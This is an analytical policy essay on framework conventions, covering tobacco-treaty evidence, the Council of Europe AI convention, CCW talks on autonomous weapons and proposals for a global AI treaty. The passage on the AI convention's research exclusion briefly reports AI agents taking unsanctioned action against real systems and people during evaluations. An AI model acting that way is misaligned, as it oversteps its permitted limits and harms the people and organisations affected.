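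Youth smoking fell most where cigarette taxes rose most. In 23 countries, the tax share of the price of the most popular cigarettes rose by at least ten percentage points between 2008 and 2012. Youth smoking rates in those countries fell 21.8 per cent below the earlier trend, compared with 7.1 per cent in countries with smaller tax rises or none. The convention did not require any of them to raise taxes, so this is better evidence that taxes reduce smoking than that the treaty does.

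These results leave out China, which the researchers analysed separately because state-owned companies sell most of its tobacco. The smoking rate among young people in China rose from 10.7 to 13.1 per cent in the decade after ratification. China is a party to the convention and has about a third of the world's smokers, so the 7.5 per cent figure does not measure the treaty's effect worldwide.

The data also include figures that a model supplied for years and countries without surveys, a weakness Hoffman and colleagues had tried to avoid. Paraje and colleagues got similar results from the 65 countries with the most surveys, which is reassuring. A harder problem is that they fitted curves to the decade before ratification and extended them for another ten years. Curves that fit the first decade almost equally well can give very different projections for the second.

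The two studies also disagree about where smoking fell. Hoffman and colleagues found the improvement in rich countries. Paraje and colleagues found the largest reduction in youth smoking in low-income countries, while in high-income countries the decline slowed after ratification. Some of the disagreement could be because one study counted cigarettes per adult and the other counted young smokers. But if the treaty had one strong effect everywhere, the two studies should have found more similar patterns.

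### How the findings fit together

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely and colleagues | 126 countries, by number of new measures | Share of people who smoke | 0.94 points lower for each extra measure |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 71 countries, before and after 2003 | Cigarettes per adult | No significant change in the global trend |
| Paraje and colleagues | 170 countries, before and after ratification | Smoking below age 25 | 7.5 per cent lower after ten years |

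Gravely's and Hoffman's results are compatible, because the measures can work even if the treaty did little to spread them. The results would be compatible even if the treaty had caused every new measure, because the effect on smoking would be small. The parties in Gravely's sample added an average of about 0.8 top-grade measures each between 2007 and 2014. At 0.94 percentage points per measure, this would lower the smoking rate by about 0.8 percentage points, or 3 per cent of its 2005 level.

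Companies sold about 5.4 trillion cigarettes in 1993, when nearly 4 billion people were aged 15 or over, which is around 1,400 per adult. If consumption fell in line with the number of smokers, a 3 per cent reduction would be about 40 cigarettes per adult a year. Hoffman's event model could detect only a difference of 364 or more, which is far larger than the effect that Gravely's figures imply.

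The two studies also weighted countries differently. Gravely and colleagues gave each country equal weight, so the Pacific island of Niue counted as much as China, whereas Hoffman and colleagues weighted countries by population in their main analysis. A policy that worked in many small countries would therefore show a clear effect in the first study and very little in the second. However, Hoffman and colleagues also found no global effect when they removed the weights.

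### The missing comparison group

Hoffman's and Paraje's teams both compared the years after the treaty with the years before. Almost every country has joined the treaty, so they had no suitable control group like the untreated patients in a drug trial. Other changes over the same period could therefore distort the results. For example, if rising incomes in Asia led people to smoke more, that could have hidden a real benefit of the treaty in Hoffman's figures.

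Studies can also overstate the treaty's effect. The Bloomberg and Gates foundations' spending on tobacco control may explain some of the fall that Paraje and colleagues attribute to ratification. McInerney considers this money important in judging the treaty's effectiveness, because so much of it went to measures the treaty contains. But the treaty may have helped attract the money, in which case it deserves part of the credit.

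Gravely and colleagues compared countries with each other, so they had a comparison group for the measures. For the treaty itself, the only comparison group was the ten countries outside it. The smoking rate fell by 2.6 percentage points in the parties and 1.8 in the ten non-parties, a gap that could easily be chance with so few non-parties.

Including more countries outside the treaty would not solve the problem either, because policies spread between countries. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a treaty can change expectations and strengthen campaigners even in countries it does not bind. Suppose Indonesia copies a warning label that a neighbour introduced because of the treaty, and smoking falls in both countries. Comparing the two would then understate the treaty's effect. If cigarette companies instead move their advertising to Indonesia to escape the treaty's rules, and smoking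 rises there, the comparison would overstate it.

Researchers can find better comparisons for a single law or programme than for the convention. In a synthetic control study, they compare a place that adopted a policy with a weighted mix of places that did not, choosing the weights so that smoking trends in the two match before the policy began. *Impact of district-level comprehensive tobacco control on smoking among adolescent boys in Indonesia* uses this method for 2013 to 2023. Because Indonesia is not a party to the convention, such a study can test the effect of tobacco control but not of the convention.

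McInerney asks what international agencies would have done without the treaty. The UN's development goals for 2000 to 2015 did not mention tobacco, while the current goals include a target to strengthen implementation of the convention. He thinks the UN would probably have set a target on tobacco anyway, but that the treaty made the subject a higher priority. This plausibly explains how priorities changed, but higher priority at the UN does not necessarily mean that fewer people smoke.

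### The record of other treaties

In 2022 Hoffman, Poirier and their team published a review of research on treaties in general, which Poirier and Hoffman summarise for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team searched 24,096 records for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties between more than two countries and found 224, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

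Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but the team found no significant intended effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Studies even linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign human rights treaties to gain approval and face few consequences when they ignore them.

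The team compared four ways of holding governments to their promises in treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion from a treaty body. The tobacco convention has no such penalties.

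However, the review does not settle whether the tobacco convention reduced smoking. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a plan for a review of this kind, listed health among the policy areas to compare, but the published comparison covers six areas, none of which is health.

To combine studies of subjects as different as child labour and pollution, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A reduction of 10 per cent with a standard error of 5 and a reduction of 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.5 both have a Z-statistic of 2. The method can therefore show whether studies tend to find effects in the intended direction, but not how large or valuable those effects are.

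Combining studies also does not correct flaws in their designs. When Hoffman and colleagues published their tobacco study in 2019, they knew of only one earlier quasi-experimental evaluation of any treaty, meaning one that tries to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. Most of the research they later combined was therefore open to the same doubts about cause and effect, and often to worse ones. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough.

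The finding on enforcement needs similar care, because governments may agree to penalties mainly for rules they already intend to keep. Treaties with penalties would then have better results even if nobody ever imposed a penalty, and adding penalties to a treaty that governments dislike might only drive them away. The team also found that treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to have larger effects, perhaps because a small group is more likely to agree at the outset.

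The studies found the largest effects when they measured from signing, much smaller effects after ratification, and none after entry into force. The team infers that the attention and contacts during negotiations may matter more than the legal duties that follow. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they are already changing course. Hoffman and colleagues had looked for an early effect of this kind in tobacco, counting from 1999 and 2003, and did not find one.

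Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" unless they include enforcement. Their method does not support a conclusion this strong, because whether a treaty is worth the effort depends on the size of its effect. Hoffman's tests would not have detected a 1 per cent reduction in the number of tobacco users, even though that would be about 12 million people at today's level.

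## AI under two existing framework conventions

Two framework conventions already apply to AI or could soon. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the 1995 minorities convention, wrote one specifically for AI. The other, from 1980, restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its parties have spent more than ten years discussing whether to add a protocol on weapons that choose their own targets.

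### What the AI convention requires

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI convention) on 17 May 2024. It was the first binding international treaty on AI. CAIDP, an American research and campaign group, reports in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) that the convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning. It also takes a risk-based approach, so governments should do more about systems that could cause serious harm.

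The duties fall on governments. Each party must "adopt or maintain measures" to make sure AI systems respect human rights and do not undermine democratic institutions such as elections and courts. These measures must reflect a list of principles, including transparency, accountability, privacy and equal treatment. The word "maintain" means that a country whose laws are already adequate does not have to pass new ones.

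Article 16, on risks and impacts, is the most detailed. Suppose a city wants software that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks. Under a law based on this article, the city would assess how the software could harm claimants, and how serious and likely that harm would be. Where appropriate, it would consult the people affected and test the software before using it. It would record the risks and what it did about them, and keep monitoring the software. Under Article 14, a claimant whose rights the software significantly affected should get enough information to challenge the decision, and have somewhere to complain.

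Each party to the treaty must consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights, but the treaty does not set a level of risk at which a system becomes unacceptable. In November 2024 the Council's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, an impact assessment method that governments can use or ignore.

### Companies, security and research

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other companies' AI, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration, which it can change at any time. This choice was a compromise, mainly with the United States, which wanted to leave the private sector out.

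A government that chooses "other appropriate measures" still has to do something, because its measures must fit the treaty's object and purpose. But it could, for example, rely on existing employment law and voluntary guidance to deal with a company's recruitment software, and other parties would struggle to show a breach. The choice matters because private companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models.

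The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. Surveillance software can therefore be exempt when an intelligence agency uses it, even if the treaty covers the same software when police use it against ordinary crime.

The treaty also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion has become harder to defend. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded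 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. Some of these tests might bring a system under the treaty, but an agent that breaks into a company's server does not obviously threaten human rights or democracy.

### Who has signed and who can join

The AI convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe's Framework Convention* names the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel, Norway and the European Union among the first to sign. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that "Europe's AI Act is going global". This was an exaggeration, since the treaty has none of the AI Act's fines or detailed rules for companies.

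Canada and Japan signed the convention in February 2025 and Albania signed on 15 June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. By then, the EU and more than 15 states had signed. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

The AI convention needs only five ratifications, but at least three must come from members of the Council of Europe. In mid-June 2026 the Dutch register gave no date of entry into force for the EU, so the convention did not yet have the ratifications it needed. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council. EU member states have left signing to the EU, so the three will probably have to come from the Council's 19 non-EU members. By June the convention had been open for signature for 21 months, longer than the tobacco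 convention took to get 40 ratifications, which suggests that a low threshold does not help much if few governments are in a hurry to ratify.

Eleven states outside the Council took part in the negotiations and can sign on the same terms as its members. Schwab and colleagues note that five of them were Latin American and the rest were high-income countries. None were in Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council's AI committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

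Any other state can join only after the treaty is in force, and only if every party consents to inviting it. One party could therefore keep China out. The tobacco convention was open to every member of WHO or the United Nations. The invitation rule may help the parties keep a shared view of human rights, but it makes the treaty poorly suited to rules that need China's cooperation.

### Which kind of framework it is

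Once the treaty is in force, its COP can recommend how to interpret and apply it and can consider additions or amendments. Each party must send its first report within two years of joining, the same deadline as in the tobacco convention. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the COP cannot punish a government that breaks the rules.

The preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, so protocols are possible. But the treaty does not specify a subject for a protocol and, unlike the tobacco convention, has no procedure for adopting one. No negotiations on a protocol appear to be under way, and there is no COP yet to start them. The lack of a procedure need not prevent a protocol. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime has two, on racist material and electronic evidence, although it was not called a framework convention.

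For now, the AI convention is a framework mainly in the sense that the minorities convention is. Each state fills in the details through its own law, so the AI convention's effect on frontier AI depends heavily on those laws. None of its articles is aimed at general-purpose models, and a government can comply without placing any specific duty on the companies that train them.

National law currently adds little. Schwab and colleagues examined general-purpose AI rules in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models.

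Not all 20 have signed the AI convention, and the study leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The study is still a warning that a treaty adds little if it leaves the choice of measures to governments on a subject where most of them have chosen guidance and strategies.

The obvious remedy is a protocol with specific duties for developers. But Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, doubts that any international instrument could bind an American government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps at home without waiting for international agreement. Both may be right, because a national law can require a company to report incidents in that country but has much less control over how the company trains its model abroad.

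### A parent treaty for weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the weapons convention) restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. It has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Governments adopted it in 1980 with three protocols, which cover mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. They later added one on blinding lasers and another on unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

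The parent treaty sets out when the rules apply, how states join and how they can add protocols, but it does not itself ban any weapon. A state must accept at least two protocols to become a party, so every party takes on some specific duties. The tobacco convention has the same effect because its duties are in the parent treaty itself.

A new protocol takes effect six months after 20 states accept it, and it binds only the states that do. A military power therefore cannot keep a protocol from taking effect by refusing to ratify it, as the United States and Russia could with the Kyoto Protocol. But the parties decide by consensus, so one government can stop them from adopting a protocol.

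### The blinding-laser protocol

The parties have used the convention to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before armies depended on them. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, pressed for the ban from the 1980s. The ICRC brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts to study what such weapons would do. By 1995 several armies were working on lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering one for export. The American defence department, which had resisted a ban, changed its policy in September that year. The parties adopted the ban as a protocol in October, and it entered into force in July 1998.

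The protocol prohibits using lasers specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, and supplying them to anyone. It defines permanent blindness as an incurable loss of sight that leaves vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. An army may still use lasers to measure distances or guide missiles, even if the lasers blind someone by accident, but it must take feasible precautions to avoid blinding people.

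This precision made the ban easy to accept. Armies gave up one weapon of doubtful military value and kept every laser they needed. Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons often cite the ban as a precedent, and it shows that governments can act early. But autonomy is a function that engineers can add to drones, missiles, guns or submarines, so it is much harder to separate from weapons that armies want to keep. The timing is also less favourable, because armed forces are reportedly already using autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

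### The elements agreed in September 2026

United Nations guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The parties began discussing them in 2014. After the 2021 Review Conference, UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, complained that a minority had again blocked talks on new law that a clear majority favoured. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (mandate reproduced in United Nations, 2025).

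The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report in September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the results at a preparatory meeting a few days later. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of that meeting. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirm that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to it. They call for enough human judgement and control to comply with that law. They also cover ways to reduce risk during a weapon's life cycle and responsibility for what the weapon does.

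Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists how Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, or to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to humanitarian law instead of all international law, which leaves out human rights law. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC (2026) had thought the same of the August draft, but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

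At the preparatory meeting, Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that humanitarian law already applied in full and that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with it. It accepted that humans must keep control but wanted each state to decide how. Austria replied that this would lead to many national interpretations and that only negotiations with a clear aim would settle what the experts had left open.

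The disagreement is largely about what the existing law means in practice. An army must distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever weapon it uses, so Russia is right that some law already applies. But that law does not specify how long a drone may search for targets without supervision, or how large an area it may cover. If each state answers these questions for itself, two armies could use very different levels of control and both claim to be following the law.

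### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a sixth protocol. Under their plan, an expert group open to all parties would meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The group would build on the September elements, but the proposal did not say what the protocol should prohibit. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 30 days of meetings over two years, with a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

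Support for a treaty was wide, though the counts measure different kinds of support. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported starting negotiations. Seventy of these were parties to the weapons convention, more than half of its members.

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes similar disruptions at earlier meetings, where some states held up debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by blocking observers.

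*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the closed talks that followed. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but the wording changes he reports show how the majority gave way.

| Stage | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Seven states' proposal, October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft in 2027 |
| Committee chair's proposal, October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
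| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, adopted text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The convention was already the framework, so nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" would be. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept it. The United States wanted voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

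The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. The parties will not decide whether to make it a binding protocol until the draft is finished. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

The Swiss view has some merit. The experts were previously asked only for elements, and they are now supposed to write an instrument. But a draft is easier to agree on when nobody knows whether it will be binding. States that oppose new law can accept strong wording in 2027 and then insist that it remain voluntary, or they can threaten to refuse a protocol unless the wording is weakened.

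### What the framework saved and what consensus cost

Supporters of a protocol could use the convention's existing forum, which the main military powers already attended, and its basic rules on how states join. They also had its small support staff and its tradition of bringing military and legal experts into the talks. Because the convention had a conference scheduled for November, the United Nations and the ICRC could direct governments to it as "the clearest path available" to binding rules, in a joint appeal quoted by ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

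Using existing institutions saved time, but the talks lost many times more. If the parties adopt a protocol at the end of 2028 and ratify it as quickly as the one on lasers, it will take effect in the second half of 2031, about 17 years after discussions began. Autonomous weapons will have changed a great deal by then, as the Collingridge dilemma describes.

The consensus rule is especially obstructive here because it lets a state block a protocol that it would not have to join. Russia could let others adopt one and stay out, but it has reasons to block it. Even without Russia's ratification, a protocol would influence how lawyers interpret existing law and could make autonomous weapons less acceptable to allies, suppliers and the public.

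The tobacco convention allows a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. That rule would have put some pressure on the opponents but would not have guaranteed a protocol. If only the 70 parties counted in September had voted in favour, 24 votes against would have defeated it. More parties supported the idea by November, when the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as backing a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. But some of them might have abstained once the United States and Russia objected.

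Defenders of consensus reply that rules on weapons achieve little unless the states that have the weapons take part. Russia called it counterproductive to discuss the subject outside the convention, and the United Kingdom also wanted to keep it there. A government that has agreed to every sentence of a protocol is more likely to join it. Consensus worked for lasers because the United States had already changed its position. But the consensus rule gives a government no reason to change its position, because the government loses nothing by waiting.

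States that want a treaty sooner can negotiate outside the convention, as they have done twice. In 1996 its parties strengthened the protocol on mines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately. They adopted a complete ban within a year. Norway led similar talks that produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008.

More than 160 states joined the mine ban, and some countries outside it stopped making or exporting mines. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the mine ban because they fear an attack by Russia, which never gave up its mines. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would also risk losing members, perhaps sooner, because a country that limits its own drones may be at a disadvantage against a neighbour that does not.

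## Proposals for a global framework convention on AI

Lawyers suggested a framework convention for an emerging technology long before anyone drafted one for AI. Abbott and colleagues first made the case for a nanotechnology convention in 2006, when governments were spending heavily on the field and knew little about its dangers. Abbott's group wanted government-run rules that could change quickly, cover every industrial country, and work with very little data.

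The shortage of data shaped the proposed convention more than any other factor. Regulators could not yet set exposure limits or restrict particular products, so the convention would start by collecting information. Countries would report on their own activities, and a scientific committee modelled on the UN's climate panel would assess risks and good practice. Companies would join a "product stewardship" programme, in which a manufacturer takes responsibility for the safety of what it makes. Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had each decided that a voluntary programme was best for the time being. The convention would merge these programmes into one, with minimum requirements that governments negotiated with industry. The industry would also have its own advisory committee.

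Abbott and colleagues insisted on government control because of ICANN, the private organisation that manages internet addresses. Critics had questioned its right to make policy for the whole internet, and in 2002 its own board concluded that "a purely private organization will not work".

They also thought nanotechnology would be easier to regulate than greenhouse gases because it was so new. No established industry would have to change, and nobody would have to share the blame for past emissions. But governments never negotiated the convention. Regulating a new technology meets little entrenched opposition, but because the technology has harmed few people and drawn little public attention, a government loses nothing by ignoring it. By the time lawyers proposed a similar treaty for AI, the public was paying attention, but the largest technology companies had invested billions.

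### Nine possible protocols

The fullest design for an AI framework convention is in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The convention would aim to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and make decisions about its future in a way that people everywhere can accept as legitimate.

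They list nine possible protocols as examples. Three concern benefits: wide access to safe AI tools and skills, the use of AI for global public goods such as vaccines, and a fair distribution of the income from AI. Four concern risks: threats to public safety, concentration of power, extremely persuasive AI systems, and military use. The other two would set up a process for decisions that affect all of humanity and encourage public reflection on human-level or sentient AI.

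The parent treaty would be short, with aims, some principles and a COP. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would leave any other institutions to the protocols so that governments could agree on the convention quickly.

Leaving benefit-sharing to a later protocol may be a mistake. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that governments and companies are more likely to promise to share their gains before they have made any. They cite the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to commit in advance to donating all profits above a very high level, such as one per cent of world economic output. A company gives up little by signing if it does not know whether it will ever earn that much. Negotiators usually leave a subject to a protocol because governments will agree more easily once they know more, but here agreement would be harder once the winners knew who they were. A promise to share the income from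 AI therefore belongs in the convention itself, even if the details have to wait.

### The safety protocol

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose negotiating the protocol on public safety early. It would address the use of AI as a weapon, for example to design a new pathogen, and the loss of human control over an AI system. They give it priority because the harm could be enormous and come within a few years, and because every country has an interest in avoiding it.

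A state that joined would have to prevent anyone under its control from developing or using AI that posed an unacceptable risk to the world. It would also have to enforce common standards and let inspectors monitor its AI facilities. Riskier systems would face stricter rules.

| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
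| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until better safeguards exist |

Five institutions would run the system. A council of governments would set the risk levels and decide on enforcement, and a scientific commission would judge which level each type of AI had reached. An agency would write the licensing standards and check that states followed them. The joint laboratory would do the most advanced work, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

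The treaty's strictness would depend on what scientists found. If AI advanced slowly and researchers learned to control it, the laboratory might have almost nothing to do and most regulation would stay national. If AI advanced quickly without reliable controls, companies would have to stop building the strongest systems, and even the laboratory would not train the most powerful ones it could.

This separates a political question, how much risk people should accept, from a technical one, how risky a given system is. The separation is useful but would be hard to maintain. Nuclear plants typically have to keep the chance of severe damage to the reactor core below one in 10,000 a year. Suppose the council set the same limit for a global catastrophe caused by AI, and the commission's experts gave estimates for a new system that ranged from one in a million to one in a thousand. Cass-Beggs and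 colleagues advise relying on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates, so the system would fail. Its developer would have a good reason to pay for better evidence. But a government that wanted the system would argue that the most worried experts were being unreasonable, and the political dispute would move from the council to the commission.

The protocol would also require far more of governments than most first protocols have. The United States and China would have to hand their companies' most advanced work to an international laboratory. That laboratory would control the most powerful AI in the world, even though the same convention might have another protocol against concentrations of power.

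Membership is a further difficulty. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that a core group could start the protocol but that it should eventually apply to every country. Until then, a state outside the protocol may build the dangerous system. They acknowledge most of these problems, listing how to persuade states to join, verify compliance and measure safety as unsolved questions, and they expect geopolitical tension to make agreement harder.

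### Why not separate treaties?

Later in 2024, Villalobos and Maas sought to complement this work with a closer look at treaty design. They started from existing rules, which were mostly non-binding, and found significant gaps even in the Council of Europe's treaty.

They think that if governments negotiated one treaty at a time, the United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on the safety of AI models, with light obligations that preserved their lead. Countries that felt excluded might respond with a second treaty, perhaps led by China, that stressed sharing benefits and stricter measures against risk. The two sets of rules could conflict, and governments could choose whichever suited them.

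A framework convention might prevent this split because it could include what each side wanted, with general duties on both safety and benefit-sharing. Villalobos and Maas add that AI suits a single regime because the same models serve many purposes and a few firms control the supply chain behind them.

They doubt that the world can safely begin with vague duties, because AI may cause harm sooner than climate change, or harm that is harder to repair. They also fear that a weak convention could make AI seem comprehensively regulated and draw attention away from better ideas. They therefore recommend a framework convention only if it includes specific duties where states already agree, verification from the start, a list of protocols that governments must negotiate, and economic incentives.

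But the deadlock that makes a framework attractive also stands in the way of each of these remedies.

### Specific duties and early verification

Villalobos and Maas find evidence of agreement in two resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China. Both support AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" and respects human rights. Villalobos and Maas conclude that a convention could include firm prohibitions, and they suggest banning highly advanced systems that can make long-range plans, that might be misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend), or that people could easily misuse on a large scale.

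This expects too much of the resolutions, which are not binding and can be supported by a government that changes nothing. A ban on systems that make long-range plans could cover the AI agents that leading companies already sell. In a deadlock, governments will accept specific duties only if these require little of powerful governments. One candidate is a rule keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Cass-Beggs and colleagues see signs that the United States and China share an interest in this. Such a rule would be valuable, but companies could still develop frontier AI as before.

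Villalobos and Maas also want an international body to check compliance as soon as the convention takes effect. Whether this is realistic depends on why governments disagree. If two governments would both accept a limit but each expects the other to cheat, inspections remove the obstacle. If one of them does not want the limit, inspections give it another reason to refuse.

Inspection also faces a technical obstacle. Inspectors would need to know who is using large amounts of computing power and for what, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many of the necessary tools were not ready.

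As a fallback, Villalobos and Maas suggest beginning with a basic system and letting the COP strengthen it without a protocol. Governments would probably accept a system that required little more than reporting incidents and test results. But any party that dislikes scrutiny could then oppose each improvement, and under a consensus rule it would usually succeed.

### Deadlines and economic incentives

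The convention could also list the protocols that governments must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. This remedy would be the easiest for deadlocked governments to accept, because it would oblige them to negotiate but not to agree, and for the same reason it would achieve the least. WHO's members set a deadline for the annex to the pandemic agreement and missed it. A government that gains from delay can meet its duty to negotiate by attending every session, and still object to every proposal.

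A list would still save the parties from arguing over which protocol to negotiate first, and it would give campaigners a deadline to cite. It would have more force if missing the deadline automatically triggered a consequence, such as a temporary limit on certain systems until the parties agreed on a permanent rule. But a government that expected to lose from the protocol would oppose such a clause.

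Economic incentives are the most promising remedy because willing governments can use them without waiting for others. Villalobos and Maas suggest that parties could open their markets only to those that meet international standards for managing risk. Parties could also reserve some of the benefits of AI for countries that comply with the treaty, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime does with civilian nuclear technology. A company that wanted to sell in those markets might follow the rules even if its own government had not joined.

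How well this works depends on which governments take part. The European Union has a large market to offer, but many of the models other countries want are American. If the United States stayed out, the parties would have to be willing to do without those models, or at least threaten convincingly to do so. China could also lead a separate group with its own benefits and conditions, and the incentives would then deepen the split the framework was meant to prevent.

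The evidence for incentives is also weaker than Villalobos and Maas suggest. They say research has demonstrated a link between economic incentives and treaty success, citing the 2022 review by Hoffman's team. That review found better results for treaties on trade and finance, but it did not test whether adding trade benefits to a security or environmental treaty makes it work better.

### Singapore's suggestion

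A UN framework convention on AI had been proposed by 2024. Before that year's UN Summit of the Future, the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions, asked governments to hold a world conference on AI in 2025 and then appoint negotiators for a convention. It cited the climate treaty as one of the precedents.

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should "explore all options", and mentioned a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards as one of them. He offered no draft or timetable. The headline of Garekar's (2026) report, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, goes further than his cautious wording.

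Balakrishnan named three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse by people who want weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic disruption. He thought it was too late to halt development because of great-power rivalry and the money involved. He wanted rigorous tests before companies release AI systems, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also said the world might need an institution to set technical standards, and mentioned the UN agencies for telecommunications and nuclear energy as examples. Like Villalobos and Maas, he argued that countries without advanced models must have a real stake in the result.

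Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, similarly called for a common international legal framework on AI in his speech to the Assembly. Support from two governments is a modest beginning, whereas WHO's members had voted for a framework convention on tobacco three years before the talks began.

The UN already has some of what a framework convention would create. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought governments, researchers and campaigners together in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A new independent scientific panel published its preliminary report there. Governments therefore have a place to meet and a body to assess the evidence without negotiating a treaty. A convention would add legal duties and a conference that can make decisions, the parts reluctant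 governments are most likely to resist.

### The declarations and the Shanghai organisation

In the week of Singapore's speech, more than 20 countries, including Singapore, and the European Union signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. According to Garekar, it calls for binding international oversight of frontier AI by governments, instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. The declaration does not itself create any binding rules.

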